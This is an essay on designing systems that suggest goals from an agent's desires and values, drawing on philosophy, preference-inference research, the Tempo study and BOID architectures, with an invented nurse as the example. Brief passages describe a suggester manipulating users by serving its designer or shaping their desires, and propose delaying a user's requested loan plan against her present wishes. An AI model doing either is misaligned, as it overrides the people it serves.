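# Suggesting goals that advance an agent's desires and respect its values: how to do it and how it fails

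## What a goal suggester does, and how desires, values and goals differ

A goal suggester is a system that proposes goals to an agent, based on a record of what the agent wants and what it values. The agent may be a person, an organisation or an artificial agent, such as a program that manages a budget on standing instructions. Careers advisers and coaches do similar work in conversation. A software suggester uses stored data, written rules or a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text). The suggester's designer is whoever sets its objectives, including any firm that sells or runs it.

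A desire is something the agent wants and may trade off against its other desires. A value is a standard the agent uses to judge its desires and goals, and it limits what the agent will do to satisfy them. A goal is a state of affairs the agent has committed to bringing about. Until the agent commits, a suggestion is only a candidate goal.

Ana, a nurse invented for this example, wants a higher income, more time outdoors and recognition at work. She gives income 0.4 of the total importance and the other two 0.3 each. Her two values are being home for dinner on at least four weekdays and never borrowing money. Her job and family leave her 12 free hours a week, and she has not decided how to use them.

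If Ana has already decided to pass a wound-care exam by June and wants a study timetable, a system that draws one up is carrying out a stated goal. A program that reads her bank records and concludes that she is saving for a house is inferring a goal she already has. Inferring a goal is hard because many different sets of motives fit the same behaviour, but the inference can be right or wrong. Until Ana adopts a suggested goal, there is no fact about which goal is hers, so a suggestion has to meet a different standard. It should advance what she wants, stay within what she values, and still have her approval once she has thought it over.

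In practice, carrying out a goal and suggesting one are hard to tell apart. If Ana types "help me do something about money" and a system replies with a savings plan, it has picked a goal for her, even if it seems to be only following her request.

### Wanting and valuing

The distinction between desires and values draws heavily on the philosophy of free will. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson tried to explain how someone can act intentionally but not freely, as an addict may. He argued that "what one most wants" can mean either the object of one's strongest desire or what one most values, and that these sometimes differ.

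Watson contrasts Hume's and Plato's views of reason. In Hume's view, reason works out how to satisfy wants it did not choose. In the terms of decision theory, it computes probabilities and expected desirabilities from scores it takes as given. In Plato's view, reason does the original ranking. A suggester that only adds up weighted desires is Humean in this sense. It can do the arithmetic correctly and still give weight to things the agent doesn't think are worth having at all.

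Watson gives the example of a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who forgo sex. One considers sex good but celibacy better, so he gives something up. The other believes that his inclinations are the devil's work, so in his own view he loses nothing. Anyone compiling a record of a person's desires can therefore ask, "Would you lose anything if this went unsatisfied?" Suppose Ana, after bad shifts, wants to humiliate her supervisor in front of the ward. Entering that as a desire with a weight of 0.05 would be a mistake, because even a small weight treats the humiliation as something she values.

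The words someone uses to state a want don't show whether it is one of their values. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant, but she wants the same thing in each case. For Watson, the difference lies in where a want comes from and what part it plays among the agent's ends. He describes someone who was brought up to believe that divorce is always to be avoided and still recoils from it, despite seeing no justification for staying married. The person expresses this aversion in moral language and feels guilt, but Watson denies that it is one of their values. Similarly, Ana would state her rule against borrowing in the same words whether it was a judgement about debt or a leftover of her parents' fear of it.

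On his account, values are the ends and principles that a person would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that most people do not quite have so articulate a conception, though most have some long-term aims and principles that they would defend. A suggester's timing matters when it asks about values, because a strong desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. Valuing something involves wanting it at least to some degree, so a professed value that never inclines the agent to act is probably not a value. Behaviour is therefore evidence about values, although people also act against them.

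### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt had drawn a related distinction in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) later reprinted beside his own in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Frankfurt is especially interested in what he calls second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt also describes two addicts with the same physical craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

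Frankfurt stops short of equating values with second-order volitions. In a footnote he remarks that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. In *Free Agency*, Watson goes further, objecting that second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires, and a person might not care which of his second-order desires prevails. Frankfurt had tried to stop the regress to ever higher orders of desire by appealing to a decisive commitment, after which no further question arises. Watson thinks this is either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, and not the ordering of desires, is what matters. I find no sign that the later literature settled the dispute quickly. T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles turn to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly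 with some of his higher-order attitudes and not others.

For goal suggestion, Watson's order of explanation fits better. He argues that people deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their existing desires should win, and that they often come to value alternatives they never desired. A candidate goal is such an alternative. Frankfurt's question is still easy to ask. If Ana admits that she would rather not care about recognition, the weight of 0.3 on recognition needs to be reconsidered. Neither account deals with where an attitude came from. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson notes that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he concedes in a footnote that the same problem affects his own view.

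A goal also involves commitment. Ana can want time outdoors for years without having a goal about it. "Walk the whole ridge path by the end of September" becomes a goal when she commits to doing it. She can also complete this goal, whereas not borrowing money has no end point.

### What a suggester might be serving instead

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things that artificial intelligence might align with and that people tend to confuse. A system can serve any one of them and fail another, as these invented proposals to Ana show.

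| What the system serves | What it proposes to Ana | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she literally says | Three evening shifts a week, after she types "find me something that pays more" | She meant more pay without missing dinner |
| Expressed intentions: what she means | The certificate she has in mind as a route to promotion | Her hospital pays nothing extra for it |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests | More overtime, since she accepted all of it last winter | She accepted because the ward was short of staff |
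| Informed preferences: what she would want if rational and informed | A demanding post that she would choose with all the facts | A fully informed person can still choose to wear herself out |
| Interests: what is good for her | Earlier nights and a swimming course | She neither wants these nor regards them as hers to pursue |
| Values: what she ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Volunteering at a hospice | Her income stays where it was, and the standard may be society's and not hers |

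Gabriel uses "values" to mean beliefs about what is morally good or bad, which a whole society may hold. Ana's dinner rule is a personal standard and need not be a moral one.

Revealed preferences deserve more suspicion than they usually get. People who have had few opportunities often learn to want less, a point that Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A suggester that relied on their past choices would propose small goals to the people who might gain most from larger ones. A suggester that advances desires within values can also miss a person's interests. It has no reason to mention Ana's blood pressure unless she wants or values her health, and somebody has to decide whether that omission is acceptable.

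### Whether values are only desires under another name

A sceptic may reply that desires and values are the same thing, motivational pull, and that "value" is a flattering word for a strong pull. John Wentworth comes close to this view in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). He holds that a person's values are roughly whatever feels "yummy" to imagine, and contrasts them with goodness, by which he means the messages people spread about what others should value. Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that Wentworth's "values" are what people ordinarily call desires.

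Other commenters gave cases where felt pull is a poor guide to what someone values. One values helping sick friends on reflection, but feels mostly annoyance at the thought of driving over with their groceries. Another cares a great deal about having a room to sleep in, but feels almost nothing when imagining it. A third compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns both. Both men feel a strong pull and each may hate himself for it, but the commenter argued that only the addict is right about what he wants to want. The strength of the feeling doesn't distinguish the two cases. Wentworth, answering a related question, treats heroin as something that overwrites a person's values, so that people have reason to avoid it beforehand but no particular reason of their own to undo it afterwards. This view is consistent, but many people will find it hard to accept that the addict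 has no such reason.

A better argument for the sceptic comes from a commenter who meant to support the other side. The commenter proposed that values are whatever helps a person make trade-offs, so nobody can tell what you value until you have to choose. If so, values look like nothing more than the weights a person uses to trade one desire against another.

A suggester can work without settling this argument if it gives desires and values different roles, in which desires determine the score and values limit which candidates may compete on score. Suppose it rates how far each candidate would satisfy each of Ana's desires, from 0 to 1. Evening agency shifts get 0.9 for income, 0 for time outdoors and 0.5 for recognition, for a weighted score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.51. Leading a paid walking group for cardiac patients gets 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, for a score of 0.47. The shifts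 score higher, but they would have her home for dinner on only three weekdays, which her values rule out, so the suggester removes them and keeps the walking group. This method works whatever values ultimately are. It works equally well for a charity with a founding charter or a program with a list of forbidden actions, even if neither has feelings.

The reply has at least two weaknesses. First, a large enough penalty can imitate a strict limit. If scores run from 0 to 1, subtracting 2 from every candidate that breaks a value ranks it below every permitted one, as a strict limit would. The two designs differ only when all the candidates break a value. The strict version then proposes nothing, while the version with penalties proposes the least bad option. Second, it is unclear which of these Ana would prefer, and the answer may depend on the value. She might well borrow to pay for a child's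 operation, in which case her "never" always had exceptions.

The other problem is that values can call for action as well as forbid it. If a user values helping sick friends, a suggester that treats values only as limits would never propose a visit. The obvious fix is to record such a value twice, as a limit and as a weighted desire, and Watson's point that valuing involves wanting gives this some support. But recording it twice also makes the boundary between the two lists less clear than the definitions suggest.

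### The steps of the task

The work of suggesting goals runs roughly in this order, and each step can fail in its own way.

1. Record the agent's desires and values. The agent may report a passing mood or an inherited aversion as a value.
2. Generate candidate goals, from explicit rules or with a language model. The candidates may be stock ambitions that would suit almost anyone and fit Ana no better than her neighbours.
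3. Test each candidate for consistency with the agent's values, other goals and resources. Two goals that each take eight hours a week may pass separately and together exceed Ana's 12.
4. Check whether the suggestions serve the designer. The system may produce a rationalised suggestion, a goal chosen because it suits the designer and then justified in terms of the agent's own desires and values.
5. Allow for changes in what the agent wants. A suggester may end up shaping Ana's desires until they match the goals that are easiest to supply.
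6. Present the suggestions. Ana may accept the first one on the list because it came first.
7. Evaluate the results. A count of accepted suggestions can rise while the number of goals that Ana still endorses a year later falls.

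## Recording what the agent wants and values

A suggester can learn what Ana wants by asking her or by looking at what she does. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a philosophical paper on AI advisers that work from each user's own values, Lang (2025) recommends using both. An adviser that relies only on what users say inherits their deceptions and blind spots, while one that relies only on data misses whatever wasn't recorded and still needs someone to interpret what was.

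### What people leave out when they state an objective

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that people would still misstate objectives in a format simpler than a reward function, which is a formula that gives every outcome a score. A person decides what to say by predicting what the system will do with it, so if she misunderstands the system, she gives an instruction that would work only if the system behaved as she expects. Researchers often blame misstated objectives on the format, since few people can write a reward function without leaving a loophole.

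Their example is a household robot. Its owner asks for a cup of tea and expects good tea, but the robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. Suppose the owner also explains how to do the job: fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which the owner doesn't know, so it can't follow the plan. It can still learn from it. By working out how the kitchen would look if the plan had succeeded, the robot gets a list of everything the owner might have been after, including tea, good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. Write G for the stated goal, G* for the full goal and S for the result the owner imagines. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that

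G ⊆ G* ⊆ S

so the robot has to find out which of the extra facts in S the owner cares about.

The owner can't imagine anyone making tea without water, so she would never think to mention the water if asked "Are you sure that's all you want?" But she can easily answer a question about a single fact, such as whether she would mind tea made without water.

The robot uses the effort in the owner's plan to help decide which facts to ask about. Someone who would accept any tea would not bother with a ladder, so facts that explain the extra steps are more likely to be part of the goal. The probability that fact f belongs to the goal is proportional to e^(−β|c − c_f|), where c is the number of steps in the owner's plan and c_f is the number in the shortest plan she would expect to achieve both G and f. β is higher for people who seldom waste steps.

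In the tea example, the robot needed 4.2 questions on average over ten runs. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot asked no questions because it could bring about everything the user expected. In the block-stacking problems, it asked almost every possible question, averaging 7.3 out of 8 in one case. The user was simulated and always answered correctly. The method also assumes that the robot knows what its user believes about it, which a real suggester would have to find out. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) later extended the approach to subgoals that the user never states.

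Ana has no finished goal for a suggester to uncover, but she can still misstate her desires. She types "more income" and doesn't mention that she wants to stay in nursing, because it never occurs to her that a program might propose selling insurance. Asking "Would you mind if the extra money came from work outside nursing?" would bring this out, though a general question like "Anything else?" probably wouldn't.

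People also leave things out for reasons that have little to do with the system. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes a person who asks an AI assistant for help with low productivity when the underlying problem is burnout. She may not realise she is burnt out, and burnout is hard to put into words. Users also give vague requests because a fluent assistant seems able to fill in the gaps, but the assistant tends to treat those requests as settled and complete. A suggester makes the same mistake if it takes "more income" at face value.

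### Turning "family matters to me" into a limit

Suppose Ana says that family matters to her when the suggester first asks about her values. She means it, but her answer rules out very few goals, because someone could defend almost any goal as good for her family.

| Candidate goal | How it could serve "family matters to me" | Weekday dinners at home | Result under a four-dinner limit |
|---|---|---|---|
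| Work two evening agency shifts a week | It pays for a family holiday | 3 | Excluded |
| Finish a course that meets on Wednesday evenings | It leads to a post with regular hours | 4 | Permitted |
| Work every Saturday for a year | It leaves the weekday evenings free | 5 | Permitted |

"Home for dinner on at least four weekdays" works as a limit because Ana and the suggester can both count dinners. Ana still has to say whether it applies to each week or to an average over several weeks, since three dinners one week and five the next average four. She decides that it applies to each week, and that a late bus doesn't count as a breach because the limit concerns what she plans.

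The precise version can lose part of what Ana meant. The Saturday job passes the test but might still be the kind of job she wanted to avoid when she said that family mattered. The suggester should therefore keep her original sentence beside the limit and use it to think of further questions, such as whether she would mind working every Saturday. There is no end to such questions, but the suggester can wait to ask this one until a candidate would take up her Saturdays.

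### What behaviour leaves open

Watching Ana avoids some of these problems, since she doesn't have to put anything into words. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to work out what someone wants. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward function, which represents the person's wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into choices and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

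Suppose Ana's ward offered her ten overtime shifts last winter and she accepted them all. Two opposite accounts fit the record.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana of accepting a shift | +1 | −1 |
| Value to Ana of declining it | −1 | +1 |
| How she chooses | She takes the option she wants more | She takes the option she wants less, because she can't refuse a colleague |
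| What the account predicts | She accepts all ten | She accepts all ten |

Choosing the simpler account does not settle what Ana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds very little to the program, so the two accounts are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as that Ana wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, or that whatever she does is by definition what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof, that a realistic account with all her particular biases would be longer than these.

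The belief that nobody consistently picks what she wants least is sensible, but the record of shifts doesn't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge one another's wants and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these "normative assumptions", and no amount of observation can supply them.

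In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house of kings and tens, which loses only in the unlikely case that Bob has the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet calling is rational for either. Armstrong and Mindermann admit in a footnote that most of us could tell which goal she had by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but they add that we would be relying on a great many assumptions about people.

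Despite the theorem, behaviour becomes informative once a designer assumes, for example, that people mostly choose what they want and make occasional random slips. That assumption fails when the errors are systematic. If Ana gives in every time the ward manager phones, a designer who assumes random slips will mistake ten failures to refuse for a strong desire for overtime. Asking her why she accepted is worth doing, but her answer is also behaviour, so the designer has to assume that she knows her motives and reports them honestly. Even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values, according to a 1983 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite.

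So the designer fills the gap with assumptions, which can determine which goal ranks first. A designer who reads the overtime as wanted might raise Ana's weight for income from 0.4 to 0.6 and cut time outdoors and recognition from 0.3 to 0.2 each. The evening agency shifts then score 0.64 and the cardiac walking group 0.38. A designer who reads the overtime as unwanted might set the weights at 0.2 for income, 0.5 for time outdoors and 0.3 for recognition. The shifts then score 0.33 and the walking group 0.59. Ana's dinner limit would exclude the evening shifts either way, but the weights also rank every candidate that her values permit. If the designer writes the assumption down beside the weights, Ana can at least dispute it.

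### Tempo: guessing from behaviour, then asking for corrections

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that combines the two sources. Tempo infers what people are working towards from their everyday computer use, then lets them correct its inferences. It looks for "strivings", the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for things a person keeps trying to do across different parts of life. If an item could ever be finished, one of Tempo's internal checks classes it as a project rather than a striving. A striving is therefore closer to a desire or a value than to a goal.

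Before recording starts, the user answers twelve questions about her roles, her typical weekday, her sources of stress, recent changes in her life and what matters to her in areas such as work, health and money. She is not asked to state her goals. Tempo then works through these stages, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash language model for the interpretation.

1. **Screenshots.** Tempo captures the screen and deletes images that contain details such as credit card numbers. A second filter blocks material that the user would probably not want to disclose. The model transcribes what remains.
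2. **Operations.** From the transcript, the model extracts single events, such as looking through YouTube results for classical music. These describe what happened and make no claim about why.
3. **Actions.** The model groups neighbouring operations that share an intention. Messaging a friend about football, searching for Gareth Bale's retirement and reading his biography become one action, following up a conversation about football.
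4. **Activities.** It then looks for patterns across days and applications. From the first author's classical music videos, food orders, research into health-monitoring services and messages about election news, it formed an activity of managing homesickness and cultural identity.
5. **Strivings.** The model combines activities into longer-term pursuits and then criticises its own list, looking for duplicates and for items too vague to mean anything. The homesickness activity and the research into family health monitoring became a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.
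6. **User corrections.** The user can reword, move, merge or remove items. Tempo keeps her wording exactly, and the program blocks any later attempt by the model to change it.

The fourth stage requires the largest inference. Many people who order food and follow an election aren't homesick, and the operations alone can't show which ones are. In another case, Tempo treated the first author's messages about ethics paperwork as evidence that he wanted professional visibility, though he was doing administration. When he removed the activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to his research and merged two strivings into one.

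Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people for the trial and analysed data from the 14 who finished with enough of it. Tempo ran on participants' laptops for seven days. They first saw its conclusions in a lab session at the end, where they rated the accuracy of each striving from −3 to +3. The mean rating was 1.25, and participants gave 80% of the strivings at least 1. They also rated strivings from two reduced versions of the system that had run on the same screenshots. The first lacked the questionnaire answers, and the second also skipped the intermediate stages between observations and strivings.

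| Measure | Full Tempo | No questionnaire | No questionnaire or intermediate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Strivings rated at least 1 for accuracy | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| The striving captures something that matters to me now | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| The whole set reflects what matters to me, not just what I do | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Mean number of strivings per person | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

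The elaborate version was no more accurate than the simplest one. The questionnaire improved individual strivings by an estimated 0.29 points across four measures (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57). The intermediate stages improved the set as a whole by 0.72 points across three measures (0.10 to 1.34). Both gains are statistically significant, but their size is very uncertain because there were only 14 people.

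The intermediate stages seem to help more with correction. When participants could trace a striving down through activities and actions, they rated their understanding of why the system had produced it at 2.14, compared with 0.00 when they saw only the striving and its screenshots. The two displays also contained different strivings, so the display may not explain the whole difference. Some participants could tell that a striving was wrong but couldn't supply a better one. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and asked for a few alternatives to choose from.

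An accuracy rating here means that someone agreed a statement described something she does or tries to do. People often accept vague descriptions of personality as uniquely their own, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence, because the system had told them something validating. Asking participants to rate strivings inferred for someone else would have shown how much of the 1.25 came from this effect, but the trial didn't do this.

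The participants were also unusual, since 13 of the 14 were students or postdoctoral researchers and all had agreed to a week of screen recording. Some changed their behaviour because of the recording. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp. The strivings leaned towards work and missed much of people's offline lives. The questionnaire also sometimes misled the system, and one participant had to point out that they were not moving into software engineering. Because the only editing session came at the end, the trial couldn't test whether corrections improve Tempo's inferences over the following weeks. Ana would be a harder case than any of these participants, because Tempo would see her bank account and shift calendar, while she works on a ward and wants to spend more of her free time outdoors.

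### When the agent disowns an entry

In Tempo, only the user can change an entry she has edited. This prevents the model's guesses from overwriting Ana's edits, but it doesn't settle what to do when Ana contradicts her own entry. Suppose she confirms in March that she will never borrow money. In November, after a bad month, she asks for help planning to buy a car on credit and says she no longer cares about the rule.

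Lang calls the difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "chase the horizon" by updating its record to the user's current values and aspirations, or "drop anchor" by keeping to those she started with. In his design, the adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, either of which can be out of date, and advises her on closing the gap between them.

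The case for following Ana's present values is that people's values change. They discover that something they worked towards has lost its appeal, or an experience makes them care about something they used to ignore. Lang points out that the law lets people rewrite their wills and divorce their spouses, which would make little sense if earlier choices always overrode later ones. An adviser that held Ana to her March answers could enforce values she no longer holds.

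The case for holding to the earlier record is that people also disown values when living up to them becomes hard. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who, when the adviser reminds her of her aim, denies that it describes her. She may be moving from "I find this too hard" to "this asks too much of anyone" only to excuse herself. Values are often hardest to keep when someone has to act on them, so an adviser that always accepts the latest statement will drop a value just when the user might have wanted support in keeping it.

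When a user rejects a recorded value, Lang sees three possible explanations. The record may have been wrong from the start, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the value but deny it because of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge. If Ana says she never had a rule against borrowing, that suggests the record was wrong. If she says she no longer has one, that suggests she has changed. But someone making excuses could say either, so neither answer rules out the third explanation.

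Lang takes another test from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who separates two kinds of conflict. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but her love of one doesn't count against the other. In the second kind, one desire conflicts with the person's principles, as when the vegetarian is drawn to the pleasure of eating meat, which by her principles shouldn't count at all. On Lang's reading, only this second kind raises the suspicion of weakness of will. Ana's choice between income and time outdoors is of the first kind, so a change in those weights needs no special scrutiny, though dropping the borrowing rule might need it.

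His solution is "co-reasoning", a conversation in which both sides have to give reasons. The adviser might ask Ana what has changed and whether she has found the rule this hard before. The adviser demands more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. Ana has to explain why the adviser should believe that her values have changed, but she doesn't have to defend the new values. By default the adviser supports the view she has endorsed after deliberation, although the conversation can override that view. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser keeps its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

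This is reasonable up to a point, but leaving the record unchanged is not neutral, because the adviser keeps relying on the old record for as long as the doubt lasts. Lang says the adviser neither vetoes nor coerces, but an adviser that can refuse to update Ana's record has a kind of veto over what it will suggest to her.

Lang's evidence for weakness of will is also shaky. He counts a feeling of having betrayed one's integrity as evidence, but Watson's example of the person who still recoils from divorce shows that guilt can outlive a value or exist without one. Lang also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery but is right to help him. Lang treats guilt as evidence that other considerations can defeat, but in hard cases there may be little other evidence.

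A suggester could keep both of Ana's statements, with their dates, and choose which to apply for now based on the stakes. If she wants to use a free trial of a budgeting course that her old rule would have excluded, it can follow her present view, since she loses little if she changes her mind. A five-year car loan is harder to undo, so the suggester could keep applying her old limit for a fortnight, tell her that it is doing so, and ask again when the bad month is over. She can still take out the loan without its help at any time. The fortnight is arbitrary, and some people would find even that short a delay patronising.

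The agent may also have no settled preference to record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open problem how to define a user's true goals when her preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete. Ana may never have considered whether her rule covers buying a car on credit. If so, the suggester's question prompts her to form a view, and its wording may influence that view.

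### What a usable record contains

To address these problems, each entry in the record needs a source, a date, a level of confidence, a scope and a history of the agent's corrections, in addition to its weight or rule. Tempo already stores some of this. For each operation, it records a confidence score from 1 to 10, an estimate of how long the observation will remain meaningful, and the reason for extracting it. It can also mark strivings that the user has edited, endorsed or rejected. Here is an invented extract from Ana's record as it stood in March.

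| Entry | Source | Date | Confidence | Scope | Ana's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: home for dinner on at least four weekdays | Her statement, then questions about particular cases | 3 March | High | Each week separately; plans, not accidental delays | Replaced "family matters to me", kept as a note |
| Value: never borrow money | Her statement | 3 March | Medium, since nobody has asked about particular cases | Unclear for emergencies and buying on credit | None |
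| Desire: higher income, weight 0.4 | Her statement | 3 March | Medium | Work within nursing | Rejected a weight of 0.6 inferred from overtime |
| Observation: accepted ten overtime shifts | Shift calendar | December to February | High that it happened, low that she wanted it | Last winter, when the ward was short of staff | "I couldn't say no" |

The last row separates what happened from what it means. If it contained only "wants overtime", Ana would not see the designer's assumption and would have nothing to check. An inferred entry should therefore include the assumption behind it, such as "people usually accept the shifts they want".

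Confidence scores need a definition too. A language model can give almost any entry an 8 out of 10, and Sapkota and colleagues found that Tempo sometimes described strivings more confidently than the evidence supported. The designer could define 8 out of 10 to mean that agents, when asked, confirm such entries about eight times in ten, and then test whether they do. This test is imperfect because people also confirm descriptions that flatter them.

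Rejected entries should stay in the record, marked as rejected. If the suggester deleted the weight of 0.6, it could infer it again from the same ten shifts a month later. Tempo handles this by telling the model not to recreate a striving that the user has called wrong. But corrections can go out of date, as inferences can, so Ana's edits need dates too, and the suggester should occasionally ask whether they still hold.

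The same format suits an organisation, but the record also has to state who can correct which entry. A charity's values may come from its founding charter and its desires from the minutes of a board meeting, and different people may speak for each. A fundraiser's remark in a planning meeting, for example, doesn't amend the charter.

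## Deriving candidate goals from explicit rules

Ana's record lists what she wants and values, but it doesn't contain any goals yet. One way to derive candidate goals from it is to write rules, such as "if a better-paid post opens, Ana wants to take it", and have a program work out what follows. Researchers developed this approach in the early 2000s for artificial agents that had to choose their own goals. A suggester can use the same approach but present the results to Ana as candidates, so that she decides which goals to commit to.

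### Why desires and goals need separate lists

Much of this work starts from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires about how it would like things to be, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, considers its options and revises its intentions. Intentions keep its behaviour stable because the agent doesn't reconsider a settled plan every time it has a new desire.

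Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg point out in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (2002) that formal versions of the model usually contained either desires or goals, not both. Some researchers called the list "desires" but gave it the logical properties of goals. They therefore said little about how a desire becomes a goal, which is the step a suggester has to perform.

Goals have to be consistent with one another. The usual formula is

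G(φ) → ¬G(¬φ)

which means that an agent with the goal φ can't also have the goal of avoiding φ. Desires need no such rule, since people often want incompatible things. Many models also extend goals to their consequences, so that if an agent has the goal φ and believes φ will bring about ψ, then ψ becomes a goal too. Dignum and colleagues note the awkward result that anyone who has a tooth filled, and expects it to hurt, has pain as a goal.

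Even compatible desires can combine into one the agent doesn't have. Someone may want to spend time with her family and want to finish a paper, but not want to do both at once. Dignum and colleagues suggest describing desires as results ("to have finished the paper") instead of activities, so that the agent can satisfy them one after the other. Doing the same in Ana's record would help keep "higher income" and "time outdoors" from being combined into a desire for paid outdoor work, which she may not want.

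They also distinguish desires, which arise within the agent, from two outside pressures, obligations and norms. An obligation is owed to a specific party, usually because of a promise or contract, and breaking it usually carries a penalty. A norm is a more stable rule that comes with belonging to a group. Ana has an obligation if she agrees to cover a colleague's shift. If nobody on her ward refuses overtime, that is a norm, and it may explain last winter's ten shifts better than any desire does.

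In their main example, a software agent shopping for one book ends up committed to buying three copies. Its owner can spend no more than $50, and cancelling the Amazon order may cost $10.

| Seller the agent pays | Total cost, with any cancellation fee | What favours this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Obligations: breaking this one probably carries the heaviest penalty |
| eBay | $45 | Norms: public commitments come first |
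| El Cheapo, a book broker | $38 | Desires: it costs least |

Each source of motivation picks a different seller. If the agent had put all three into one list of goals, the list would have been inconsistent, with no record of why each item was there. With separate lists, it can at least apply a policy for choosing between them. Dignum and colleagues don't offer a general policy, and they add that the right choice may depend on facts outside all three lists, such as whether the owner expects to use eBay again.

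### How BOID builds a set of goals

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) turned a similar set of lists into an algorithm. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each is a component containing rules. The design extends a logic by Richmond Thomason, who treats desires as defaults, which are conclusions that stand unless something defeats them. In a later draft, Thomason (2010) calls these "prima facie" desires and identifies goals with the desires that remain once the agent has considered everything.

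A BOID rule has the form a ⇒ w, read as "if a, then normally w". In the beliefs component, it means that the agent believes w when a holds. In the desires component, it means that the agent wants w when a holds. The algorithm builds up a set of statements, E, and checks each rule against it:

a ⇒ w is applicable to E if a ∈ E and ¬w ∉ E

The rule's condition must already be in the set, and its conclusion must not contradict the set. Every rule also has a priority number, and the rule with the lowest number is applied first. The procedure runs as follows.

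1. Put the agent's observations into E. No rule can override them.
2. Apply the belief rules until none of them adds anything.
3. Apply one rule from the component with the next priority.
4. Return to the belief rules with the enlarged set, in case the addition has triggered a new belief.
5. When a component has nothing more to add, move to the next one. Stop when no rule in any component adds anything.

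At each step, the program also adds whatever follows logically from the statements in E. The finished set is called an extension, and it contains both the agent's beliefs and the goals that it passes to a planner. (The printed definition doesn't say that a rule must add something new. Taken literally, the first rule to apply would stay applicable forever and block everything below it, but the description of the procedure makes the intention clear.)

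In one worked example, the agent wants a long vacation but believes that it can't get time off and that there will be no vacation without time off. If the program applies beliefs first, it adds "no time off" and then "no vacation", which blocks the desire. If it applies desires first, it adds "vacation" before applying the beliefs that would rule it out, and the final set contains both "vacation" and "no time off". Broersen and colleagues call this wishful thinking, and they consider only "realistic" agents, whose beliefs come first.

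That leaves six possible orders for the other three components, and the order defines the type of agent. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse. A stable, or simple-minded, agent ranks its existing intentions above both. If it intends to go to the cinema and then finds that it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. An open-minded agent ranks its intentions last and would visit her if it also ranked obligations above desires.

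Broersen and colleagues list 15 kinds of conflict, from a clash between two beliefs to one that involves all four components. A complete order settles them all and produces a single extension. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) note in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* that a designer can also leave some components unranked. The program then builds several extensions, one for each way of resolving the tie, and another component has to select one.

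### Ana and the night-shift post

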